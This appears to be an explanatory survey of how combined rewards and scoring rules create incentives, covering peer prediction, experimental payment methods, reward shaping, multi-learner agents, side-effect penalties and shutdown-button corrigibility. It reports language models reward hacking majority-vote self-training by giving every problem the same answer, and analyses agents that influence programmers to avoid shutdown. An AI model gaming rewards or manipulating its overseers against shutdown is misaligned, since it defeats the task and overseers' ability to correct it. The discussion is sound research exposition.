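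These results treat the thing being measured as fixed. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where an interested party can change it. For example, a landowner paid for carbon stored in soil can dry the ground before the measurement, which raises the readings of most sensor models. In the paper's model, sensor i reads θ + αᵢs plus random noise, where θ is the true carbon level, s is the amount of drying, and αᵢ is that sensor's response to drying. Each reporter submits a normal distribution and is paid for predicting another reporter's reading. The score is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier penalties for every possible threshold.

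This score is strictly proper, but it does not stop the landowner. If drying raises every reading equally, the reporters agree as well as before, and the readings look the same as they would with more carbon. Song and colleagues consider payment rules that use only the reports and never pay an honest landowner less for having more carbon. They prove that such a rule can deter the landowner if and only if the sensors respond to drying by different amounts. Suppose one unit of drying raises one sensor's reading by 1 and another's by 2. Ignoring noise, readings of 11 and 12 then imply a true level of 10 and one unit of drying.

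Song and colleagues tested this with eight sensor models and 37,280 European soil samples. When they simulated a change in moisture, ordinary ways of combining the readings gave up to 57% too much credit, while the joint estimate of carbon and drying stayed nearly unbiased. But the joint estimate was less accurate when the landowner was honest, and it had only modest power to detect drying. The guarantee also assumes that the reporters don't collude.

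### One model as its own peers

AI developers have used a simple form of peer comparison to train models on problems without known answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, write 32 solutions to each problem. The program treated the most common final answer as correct, gave a reward of 1 to each solution with that answer and 0 to the rest, and updated the model. It then repeated this with new problems, so the model's latest answers always determined the reward.

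At first this worked well. They trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems it hadn't trained on. In all three cases, peak accuracy was roughly double that of the original model. With MATH (12,000 training problems) and a set of 919 problems from an American mathematics competition, peak accuracy was about as high as with training on the true answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it was 75% of what training on the true answers gave.

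A proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) helps explain these gains and their limits. For a single problem, training on majority votes pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time, that answer will usually win the vote, and training will make the model give it more often, whether it is right or wrong.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement suddenly rose. The model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. It also collapsed on MATH when trained for longer. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving every problem the same answer earns the maximum reward, and that this may be easier to learn than mathematics.

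*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses earned full reward because all the other samples also gave 0 as their final answer.

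The guarantees for independent reporters don't prevent this. The truth serum makes honesty best for one person when everyone else reports honestly. When one policy writes every report, a change in the policy changes all of them, so there is no independent report to contradict them. A mistake the model is prone to make will also appear in most of the samples, so they aren't independent evidence even though the program draws them separately. The same is true of any other report in which the policy grades itself, such as a second output listing its own faults.

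Subtracting agreement across problems would remove the reward for always answering 0. But a model that always answered with the last number in the problem would still earn nearly the full reward, because its answers would match on each problem and rarely match across different ones. All the samples for a problem come from the same prompt, so any feature of its wording can coordinate them.

Shafayat and colleagues found that using a frozen copy of the original model to choose the majority answers made training much more stable, with similar accuracy. The model being trained can no longer influence the answers that determine its reward, so condition (b) holds again, but it can still learn the frozen model's mistakes. Training only on the easiest third of DAPO also prevented collapse over three passes through the data. The program could select those problems without using true answers, by measuring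 how often the original model's answers to each one agreed.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes newer safeguards. TTRL-Guard intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. Co-Rewarding compares answers to related questions and uses a slowly changing teacher model. The survey concludes that these methods make models less likely to reinforce their own errors, but that the reward still depends on what the model already tends to answer.

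A few known answers can provide an outside check. Shafayat and colleagues set aside about 174 problems, 1% of the DAPO dataset, and used their true answers to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its peak at that point.

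## What if the agent's preferences or effort link the payments?

Separate payments can still interact because one agent receives them all. If that agent dislikes risk, one payment can serve as insurance for another. If the agent has limited time or energy, working to earn one payment leaves less of it for earning the others. A designer who checked only the payment rules would miss both interactions.

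### Insurance against a wrong guess

In an example from Healy's lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), two players each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice, and both earn $1 if their choices match. Each player also earns another $1 for correctly guessing what the partner will choose.

Suppose a player thinks there is a 60% chance that the partner will choose left. If the player chooses left and honestly guesses that the partner will too, the player earns $2 with probability 60% and nothing otherwise. If the player chooses left but guesses that the partner will choose right, the player earns $1 for certain, because either the choice or the guess will pay, but not both. A player who cares only about the expected amount prefers the honest plan, which is worth $1.20. A player whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the money prefers the sure dollar, which gives a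 satisfaction of 1, compared with an expected 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85 from the honest plan.

This is called hedging. The player in the example hedges unless they are at least 71% sure of the partner's choice. Choosing right and guessing left would also guarantee a dollar, so an experimenter who sees a mismatch can't tell whether the choice or the guess is false.

The temptation to hedge depends on what else the player has. If the same player counts a $10 participation fee as part of the money at stake, hedging is worthwhile only when they are less than about 51% sure, because an extra dollar matters much less to someone who already has $10.

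Payments can also interact when they depend on unrelated events. Someone who has just kept $90 in one task may take more risks in the next because they feel richer. Risk also averages out over many independent gambles. Suppose the square-root player can have either $1 for certain or a 50% chance of $2.20. One gamble is worth 0.74 to this player, and the certain dollar is worth 1. But ten independent gambles are worth 3.27, while ten certain dollars are worth only 3.16. An experimenter who paid for all ten choices would therefore underestimate how much this player dislikes risk. A plain-language account from Ohio State University compares such gambles to shoes, because they can be worth more together than separately.

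### Do people hedge?

In *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008) tested this with a game of trust. The first player can either end the game, which gives both players 10 units of experimental money, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can share, which gives both players 14, or keep more, which leaves 7 for the first player and 17 for the second. Each subject decided what to do as second player, guessed how many of the nine others in the room had chosen to share, and then decided whether to trust as first player. An exact guess earned 15 units, and the payment fell with the square of the error.

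A subject who trusts can hedge against being let down by guessing too low. Thirty subjects received the sum of their payments for the game and the guess. Another thirty received only one of the two, chosen at random, at double the exchange rate. If people hedged, the first group should have trusted more often, or its trusting subjects should have made lower guesses. Sixteen subjects trusted in the first group and 17 in the second, and the trusting subjects' guesses averaged 6.13 and 6.18. With so few subjects, however, the comparison could easily have missed an average shift of one player in the guesses.

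The same team also tried to make hedging easier to notice. They told 38 subjects about nine imaginary stocks, each with a 51% chance of doing well. A subject could take 10 units for certain or invest in one stock, which would pay 14 if it did well and 7 if it did badly. The subject then guessed how many of the nine would do well. The best guess was five, but an investor could reduce the overall risk by guessing four. Only 2 of the 25 investors guessed four, while 4 guessed six, which could only be a mistake.

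Blanco and colleagues chose these numbers so that hedging would cost very little, but it also reduces risk very little. Guessing four instead of five lowers the standard deviation of an investor's total from about 3.6 units to 3.5, and the expected total by 0.03. Someone with square-root preferences over the money earned in the session would still do slightly better by guessing five. The result is therefore weak evidence about what people do when hedging is clearly worthwhile.

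The journal version published two years later, *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010), reached a different conclusion. It found that many subjects hedge if the opportunity is easy to see and the incentive is strong. Some subjects also expected others to hedge and changed their own play in response, so hedging can distort the behaviour of people who don't do it themselves. Hedging was still not a major problem when the opportunity was not so prominent.

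Experimenters often try to prevent hedging by paying very little for the guess. This protects the choice in the main game, but it can make the guess less honest. If the square-root player has no other money and a right guess earns only 10 cents, an honest guess gives a total value of 0.63 and a hedged one 0.73. The player now hedges unless they are at least 87% sure, because the 10 cents are worth most when the game has paid nothing. Other experimenters pay for a guess about someone other than the player's own partner. This makes the two payments less related, but Blanco and colleagues point out that some chance to hedge remains.

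### Paying for one decision at random

The second group in the 2008 experiment had no reason to hedge. Suppose a coin toss in the left-or-right game decides whether the experimenter pays $2 for a match or for a right guess. The honest player has a 60% chance of winning the $2, compared with 50% for the hedger. Anyone who prefers $2 to nothing should therefore be honest, however much they dislike risk.

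The idea dates back to at least 1954, when Savage, whom Healy quotes, described a hot man who would most like a swim, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once the man is sure of his swim, he may prefer the beer to the shower, so a second choice between those two no longer reveals his original ranking. Savage credited W. Allen Wallis with the solution: have the man rank all three, then draw two at random and give him the one he ranked higher.

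Azrieli and colleagues worked out in 2018 what each payment method requires. Paying for every choice, or pay-all, requires "no complementarities at the top", which means that the agent's favourite from each choice, taken together, must make the best bundle. The hot man's preferences break this condition because his favourites are a swim and a shower, but he would rather have a swim and a beer. If the experimenter can assume this condition and nothing else, pay-all is essentially the only method under which choosing truthfully is best for the agent.

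Pay-one-at-random needs a different assumption, that subjects reject dominated gambles. One gamble dominates another if its prize is at least as good in every outcome and better in at least one. Suppose a die roll decides which of six choices counts. Each false choice makes the prize worse on the roll that selects it and doesn't change the prize on the other five. Honest answers therefore dominate all others, and subjects should give them regardless of their attitude to risk.

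Azrieli and colleagues also prove that, under this assumption alone, pay-one-at-random is essentially the only truthful method. If lying could win a subject a better prize on some roll of the die, some subject could care enough about that roll to lie. Honest answers must therefore win the best available prize on every roll, so the experimenter must be able to identify that prize from the answers. If no two questions offer the same prizes, the experimenter can learn only the subject's favourite within each question. On each roll, the experimenter must then give either the prize the subject chose in one of the questions or a fixed prize, such as $10 whatever the subject answered.

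The word "essentially" allows for overlapping questions. Someone who has chosen between x and y, y and z, and x and z has revealed a favourite among all three, so the experimenter could pay that favourite on some rolls. If the experimenter can't assume anything about how subjects value gambles or bundles, no method can ensure truthful answers to more than one question.

A lottery does not remove links in the payments themselves. If a coin toss decided whether the trivia model received its correctness reward or its confidence reward, every combination of answer and confidence would earn half as much on average as before, so an absurd answer with confidence 0 would still beat a serious attempt in the same cases. Training that maximises the average reward already values the total linearly, so the coin toss would only add noise, though some algorithms rescale rewards in ways that break this linearity.

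### When the lottery distorts answers

The assumption about dominated gambles is weak when the prizes are snacks or sums of money, but more demanding when the prizes are gambles. Healy gives an example that dates from 1986. In one question, a subject chooses between $1 and a gamble with a 50% chance of $3. In the other, the subject chooses between $2 and the same gamble. The experimenter then tosses a coin to decide which answer counts.

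Suppose the subject underweights chances, treating a 25% chance as 15%, a 50% chance as 40% and a 75% chance as 60%. The gamble is then worth 3 × 0.40 = $1.20, so the honest answers are the gamble in the first question and $2 in the second. Combined with the coin toss, these answers give a 75% chance of at least $2 and a 25% chance of $3. A subject who works out these overall chances values them at 2 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.15 = $1.35. Falsely choosing $1 in the first question would guarantee at least $1 and give a 50% chance of $2, which the same subject values at 1 + 0.40 = $1.40.

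The subject lies only because they combine the coin toss with the gamble. If they thought about each question as though it were the only one, they would answer honestly. In an experiment Halevy reported in 2007, only 17% of subjects valued two-stage lotteries as if they had combined the stages, and nearly all of that 17% also treated unknown odds as standard theory recommends. Subjects who combine the stages but depart from standard theory on unknown odds, and so might have a reason to lie, may therefore be rare. But Halevy paid subjects for all four valuations, a method that can itself distort answers.

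Pay-one-at-random can also fail if a question depends on an earlier answer. Suppose a subject prefers a to b and b to c. They choose one of the three, then choose again from the two that are left. The first choice has a 40% chance of counting and the second has a 60% chance. An honest subject chooses a and then b, which gives them a 40% chance of getting a. Choosing b first and then a raises that chance to 60%. Healy solves this by fixing a full list of questions in advance, using the subject's answers to work out how they would have answered each one, and paying for one question from that list.

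*Validated RIS* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2025) tested directly for distortion. The researchers gave 1,003 people 24 questions and told them that at most one would count. Each person then answered one of the questions again. Before doing so, about half learned that this answer alone would determine their pay, and the rest learned that it wouldn't affect their pay. A separate group of 490 people answered only one question, for certain payment. The table shows how many people took the safer option or, in the last row, correctly said which of two pictures had more dots.

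| Decision | One of 24, paid at random | Certain to count | Unpaid | Only question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for certain, or an 80% chance of $7 | 82% | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| 25% chance of $5, or 20% chance of $7, as two-stage lotteries | 74% | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| The same chances as one-stage lotteries | 54% | 75% | 45% | 64% |
| Which picture has more dots? | 61% | 84% | 49% | 79% |

According to their tests, the lottery distorted the last two decisions but not the first two. It also distorted the relationship between answers in five of the six pairs of decisions. For example, standard theory predicts that someone who takes the safer option in the first row will also take it in the third, and vice versa. A researcher using only the answers given under the lottery would estimate that 59% of people are consistent in this way, compared with a corrected estimate of 69%.

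Effort explains the result for the dots. Attitudes to gambling can't, since everyone would rather win the larger prize. People spent a median of 20 seconds on the dots in the first part, where a right answer was worth only about 10 cents extra on average, and 57 seconds when the answer was certain to count and a right one was worth an extra $5. Weak incentives may also explain the result for the one-stage lotteries, because these were the only other decision on which paid and unpaid people clearly differed.

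Which decisions count as distorted depends on the comparison. If the separate group is the standard, the two-stage lotteries also look distorted, and the gap for the one-stage lotteries is half as large. Of the earlier studies that Calford and Chakraborty review, six found no distortion, five found some, and two had mixed results. Most of these studies had smaller samples.

### Bidding in two auctions at once

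A lottery also requires someone who controls all the payments. Separate sellers who each run an auction can't agree to cancel all but one auction at random. Suppose each seller uses a second-price auction, and a bidder values one item at 10 and has no use for a second. The highest rival bid in each of two auctions is 4. If the bidder honestly bids 10 in both, they win two items, pay 8 and gain 2. If they enter only one auction, they pay 4 and gain 6.

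A bidder who knew the rival bids could simply enter one auction. Suppose instead that the bidder knows only that the highest rival bid in each auction is 4 with probability q and otherwise above 10, independently of the other auction. The bidder then gains 6q on average from entering one auction and 12q − 10q² from entering both, so entering both is better only if q is below 60%. The best strategy with two auctions therefore depends on what the bidder expects the rivals to do, whereas in a single second-price auction the bidder can bid 10 without knowing anything about them.

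In *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012) replace truthfulness with smoothness, a property that holds for the combination if it holds for each auction. Smoothness concerns what bidders could gain by changing their bids, and they use it to show that the items go to people who value them reasonably highly. In simultaneous second-price auctions, the total value of the items to their winners is at least half of the best possible total.

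The argument is short if each bidder wants only one item. Suppose the bids are stable, meaning no bidder can gain by changing their own bids, and the best possible allocation would give Ann an item worth v to her. She could bid v on that item and nothing on the others. She would then either win it for the highest rival bid or lose it to a rival who had bid at least v. Either way, her profit would be at least v minus the current highest bid for that item. Since she can't gain by switching, her current profit must already be at least this large.

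The bidders' total profit is at least the best possible total value minus the sum of the winning bids. If no bidder bids more than their items are worth to them, the winning bids add up to at most the current total value. Total profit is also at most the current total value. The current total value is therefore at least the best possible value minus itself, so it is at least half the best possible value.

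The general theorem also covers bidders who want several items or are unsure what others will bid. It requires that items in different auctions aren't complements, like a left and a right shoe, and that bidders don't overbid, though they may when several second-price auctions run together. First-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bids, don't need the condition on overbidding and have a better guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If first-price auctions run one after another and each bidder wants only one item, the guarantee falls to about 32%.

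The first-price auction has the better guarantee, but it isn't truthful even on its own, because a bidder who bids their true value never makes a profit. These results are useful to a designer who wants to allocate items well, but not to one who wants to learn what the items are worth to each bidder.

### When tasks compete for effort

The people who looked at the dots for only 20 seconds had little to gain from looking longer. An agent may also neglect a task because another one pays better. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker who divides effort among several tasks, each with its own rate of pay.

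Suppose a worker puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another, at a personal cost of

½(t₁² + t₂²) + ½t₁t₂.

The last piece makes each task more tiring if the worker is also doing the other. If the rates of pay are a₁ and a₂, the worker increases each effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns:

a₁ = t₁ + ½t₂ and a₂ = t₂ + ½t₁.

Solving these equations gives t₁ = (4/3)(a₁ − ½a₂), and t₂ is the same with the rates swapped. With rates of 1 and 0.6, the worker puts 0.93 into the first task and 0.13 into the second. If the employer raises the second rate to 1, both efforts become 0.67. Effort on the first task falls by more than a quarter, although its rate hasn't changed.

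If the second task's rate is below 0.5, the worker ignores that task, because the pay wouldn't make up for even the first bit of effort. An employer who introduced a bonus this small would see no response and might wrongly conclude that the worker didn't care about money.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, for any number of tasks, effort's response to the rates is the inverse of the matrix of the cost's second derivatives. If all the cross-derivatives are zero, each rate affects only its own task. If they are negative, so that work on one task makes another easier, raising one rate raises effort on both.

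The conflict is worst when the employer can't measure one of the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss schools that pay teachers according to test scores. Suppose tests measure basic skills but not curiosity, and teachers encourage some curiosity without being paid for it. With the costs above, each extra unit of effort on basic skills reduces effort on curiosity by half a unit. Even with no random error in test scores, the best rate for basic skills is only half their value if the two are equally valuable, and zero if curiosity is twice as valuable.

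If a worker minds only the total effort, not how it is split between two tasks, they put all of it into whichever task pays more. To get effort on both, the employer has to pay the same rate for each. When one task can't earn a bonus because nobody can measure it, the other shouldn't earn one either. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Such a bonus could lead a builder to neglect quality, which is harder to measure.

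An employer can therefore encourage a task by paying more for it or by paying less for competing tasks. The employer can also divide the work between people. In a version of the model with two workers, the employer does best to give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, along with strong incentives, and give the other worker the rest.

### Honest scores that reward too little work

A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they believe, but the reward may be too small to get them to gather information first. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) start from this problem in their own teaching, where students review one another's homework. A student can read the work carefully, or skip it and report the class average. Grades have a maximum, so the instructor can give a review a score of at most 1.

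Suppose the review covers n yes-or-no criteria. Before reading the work, the student thinks yes and no are equally likely for each one. Careful reading reveals the answer to each criterion with probability 1/n, independently of the others, so on average it reveals one answer. The student earns 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Knowing the answer to a criterion therefore raises the expected score on it from ½ to 1.

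If the instructor averages the n scores, each known answer raises the grade by 1/(2n). Reading reveals one answer on average, so the expected gain from reading is also 1/(2n), which is 0.05 with ten criteria and 0.005 with a hundred. The student would honestly report whatever they learned, but has little reason to read.

Now suppose the instructor scores only the criterion on which the student's report implies the highest expected score. A student who has found at least one answer expects 1, and a student who has found none expects ½. The expected gain from reading is

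½(1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ),

which is 0.33 with ten criteria and never falls below 0.31. If reading the work is as unpleasant as losing 0.1 of the grade, a student with ten criteria will do it under this rule but not under the average.

This rule is still proper because reporting honestly leads the instructor to the criterion with the best expected score, and the score for that criterion rewards an honest answer. Li and colleagues prove that a rule of this type always gives at least one-eighth of the strongest possible incentive for effort, while averaging can be worse by a factor proportional to n. But the student has little reason to be careful about the other answers. In an equivalent version, the student picks one criterion and reports only on that.

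Checking one criterion at random gives the same expected score as averaging, so it has the same weakness. It discourages people from hedging their honest answers, but it can leave them with too little reason to work on those answers. An experimenter can avoid this by multiplying the prize by the number of questions, but an instructor can't do the same with a grade.

### Caps and floors

An instructor might instead make each score larger, add them up, and limit the total to the allowed range. But this can reward lying even if every individual score is proper. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for students who choose how much work to do on each of several tasks.

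Suppose a test has two yes-or-no questions, and each pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and ½ for "don't know". A student who is completely unsure can't gain on average by guessing, and a student who leans one way does better to answer. Now suppose the instructor subtracts 1 from the total but never gives less than 0. A student who is completely unsure of both answers gets 0 for answering "don't know" twice. If the student guesses on one question instead, the total is either ½ or −½, and the floor raises the −½ to 0, so the guess is worth ¼ on average.

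A cap has the opposite effect. Suppose the instructor subtracts nothing but limits the total to 1.5. A student who is certain of the first answer and 70% sure of the second would average 1.35 by answering both, since they would get 1.5 if the second answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Saying "don't know" to the second question guarantees 1.5. A student who cares only about the average grade therefore behaves as if they disliked risk under the cap and liked it under the floor.

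Hartline and colleagues solve this by keeping the total away from both limits. They shift the scores so that a student who does no work starts in the middle of the range, and they raise the maximum from 1 to 11. If there are many tasks and none counts for too much, the total rarely reaches either limit. They prove that the sum, cut off at the limits, is then proper, and that the instructor gets at least as much valuable work as one who could see the students' effort directly but had a maximum grade of 1.

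If the instructor can't raise the maximum, this works only when the total is fairly predictable. When each task is unlikely to teach the student anything, a better rule gives full marks for a set number of right answers with no mistakes, and zero otherwise. Students who fall short would guess the rest. To remove the reason to guess, the rule can instead give them a share of full marks equal to the chance that those guesses would have succeeded. Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of the two methods is within a constant factor of the best possible rule, so the loss doesn't keep growing with the number of tasks. The constant in their proof is 1,091, however, so the proof doesn't show that the loss is small.

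## When can a reward be added to a task with many steps without changing the best behaviour?

In a task with many steps, early actions determine which rewards an agent can earn later. Suppose a delivery robot gets one reward for delivering parcels and another for keeping its battery charged. A trip to a distant customer earns the first reward but lowers the second, because it leaves the robot far from its charger. Condition (b) fails at almost every step of a task like this, as it does when one forecast alters the event used to score another. It fails because each action changes the state, meaning everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, and the agent earns all its later rewards from the new state. Two rewards are separate only if the task splits into parts that don't affect each other.

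A designer can still add a reward safely if the total it adds is the same whatever the agent does.

### A bonus for getting closer

Designers often add rewards because the original one comes too late to learn from. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it earns any reward. Adding smaller rewards along the way to guide it is called reward shaping.

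In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded on part of each circle and wasn't penalised on the rest.

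Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions with the goal at the end. Suppose there are four positions, each move between them earns −1, and the move from the last position to the goal earns 100. Going straight from the first position to the goal earns 100 − 3 = 97. If the designer adds 3 for each forward move between positions, a forward move earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1. The direct route then earns 106, but an agent that first goes back and forth a hundred times earns 206. If there is a time limit, the best plan is to go back and forth until just enough time remains to reach the goal.

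The designer can fix this by also subtracting 3 from the reward for each move back. Going forward and back then reduces the total by 2, as it did before there was a bonus. Every route to the goal gains exactly 9, so the total for the direct route rises from 97 to 106, and the total for a route with one such detour rises from 95 to 104.

### Rewards that cancel out

The general version of this fix comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as a measure of how close it is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

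F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives after t steps counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. In the bicycle example γ is 1, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9.

To see why this is safe, suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

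The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Everything in the middle cancels in this way, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If every state in which the task can end has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the task never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because the first piece then shrinks to zero. The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. The best policy therefore remains the best, and any policy that was nearly the best remains so.

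Omitting the discount factor γ from the formula can change the best behaviour. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). An agent that moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back gains 3, then loses 3 one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 2.7, so the agent gains 0.3 by returning to where it started. With γ included, the gain and the discounted loss are both 2.7.

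The condition on final states is also easy to miss. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the usual rule that all final states must have a potential of zero. The goal in the bicycle example has a potential of 9, which is harmless because every ride ends there. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), a language model's bonus is the change in a judge's score as its response grows. The score starts at zero, so the changes add up to the judge's score for the finished response. The paper presents the bonus as leaving the best policy unchanged, but that doesn't follow from the cancellation argument, because the remaining score depends on what the model wrote.

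Adding potential-based rewards together also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, because two of them with weights w₁ and w₂ are equivalent to one reward with the potential w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂. This holds for any weights, including negative ones. The potential can also change over time, provided each reward uses the current potential for the state the agent enters and the earlier potential for the state it leaves.

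Ng and colleagues also prove that this form is necessary when the designer knows nothing about how the task works, because any other added reward could make a worse policy score best in some task. Other rewards may still be harmless in a particular task. For instance, the original bonus for moving forward would do no harm on a one-way street, because the bicycle couldn't turn back to collect it again.

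A shaping reward of this kind affects how fast an agent learns. If each state's potential equals the most reward the agent could still earn from there, the best next action is the one with the highest immediate reward, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that certain common learning algorithms make the same updates whether they receive these rewards or instead start from estimates based on the potential. The potential can therefore guide the agent toward reward, but it can't express a second goal. A designer who wants the robot to be careful as well as fast needs a term that changes the best policy, or a rule that gives one objective strict priority over the other.

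Developers of language-model agents have begun to use this idea, but with less than the full guarantee. *TACO* (2026) scores whether the model would answer correctly before and after a tool call, and rewards the call with the second score minus the first. The paper notes that this reward has the right form, but does not claim that training preserves the best policy, because its algorithm rescales the rewards. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) likewise treats a potential as a model of what a good step reward would look like, because nobody knows the true value of a half-finished proof. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the theorem for language-model agents with a fixed number of steps, but its experiments set the potential to zero and reward only the quality of the final result.

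### One learner for each reward

A designer could also give each reward its own learner, as *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposes. Each learner estimates how much of its own reward the agent will eventually collect after each possible action. These estimates are called Q-values. An arbiter adds up the learners' Q-values for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. Each learner may need only part of the state, which can make learning much easier.

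The method depends on how the learners account for later actions. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, each learner estimates future reward as if the agent will always take the action that is best for that learner's own reward. But the arbiter chooses the actions, and it can't follow every learner's best plan at once.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent can do task 1, do task 2 or wait. Either task ends the episode. Suppose each task earns 1 for its own learner and nothing for the other, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The total value of doing either task now is 1. Each learner values waiting at 0.9, because it assumes that the agent will do that learner's task next. The arbiter adds these values to get 1.8, which is more than 1, so the agent waits. It faces the same choice at every step, so it waits forever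 and earns nothing.

The mistake is to find the best future for each reward separately and add up their values, instead of finding the one future with the highest total reward. The first number is never smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever no single course of action is best for every reward.

Russell and Zimdars avoid the problem with another algorithm, Sarsa, in which each learner updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. In the example, the agent waits repeatedly at first, so each learner updates its estimate for waiting using the value of waiting again. If every update fully replaces the old estimate, the total for waiting falls from 1.8 to 1.62 after one wait and below 1 after six, and the arbiter then chooses a task. Because all the learners now use the same next action, their estimates add up to the value of a single course of action that the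 agent can actually follow.

Laroche and colleagues prove that if every learner sees the whole state and learns from the arbiter's best action, the combined updates are identical to those of one Q-learner trained on the summed reward. If the learners see only parts of the state, their estimates are generally not guaranteed to converge. In a simplified Ms. Pac-Man video game, adding noise made learners very unstable if each assumed its own best action would be taken, while learners that used the arbiter's action were robust to it.

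Q-decomposition's separate learners make the summed reward easier to learn, but they don't remove trade-offs between the rewards. When the method works perfectly, it finds the best policy for the sum. If that policy gives up some of one reward to earn more of another, the arbiter will too.

### Penalties that make an agent undo its work

Safety researchers have studied sums in which one term rewards a task and another discourages unwanted side effects. It would be hard to list everything a robot shouldn't break, so a designer might instead penalise any large change to the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

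r − βd,

where r is the task reward, d measures how far the world is from some baseline, and β is the penalty's weight.

One natural baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world where a vase moves along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalised for it at every later step. The agent can stop these penalties by putting the vase back on the belt. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step and 15 steps remain after the agent collects its 50. The agent ends with 35 if it leaves the vase off the belt, and with 47 if it puts the vase back and the penalties stop after three steps.

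Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. They tried eight versions of the penalty with this baseline, and for each they chose the best of eight weights between 0.1 and 300. Five versions still led the agent to put the vase back, and a sixth did so some of the time. The other two penalized only changes that the agent couldn't reverse, so they did not penalize taking the vase off the belt.

The tested solution compares the world with how it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent then receives one penalty for each change, at the time it makes the change, and can't cancel that penalty by reversing the change later. None of the eight versions led to offsetting with this baseline.

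But some offsetting is useful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the newer baseline, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door and recovers none of that penalty by closing it, so it has no reason to prevent the damage.

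Another proposal is to keep the baseline in which the agent does nothing and also reward the agent at every step after it completes the task. This gives the agent a reason to leave the vase safe, but also a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it would lose those later rewards. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting remains unsolved.

### Joining a task to an off switch

The conflict between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown also appears when the designer rewards both directly. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study an agent that takes one action, waits while its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and then takes a final action. The agent is rewarded for shutting down if the button was pressed, and for the task otherwise.

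Suppose the task is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent could spend effort influencing them, which would lower the value of the task to 9 and change the chance of a press to either 10% or 90%. The table shows the agent's expected reward.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
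| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

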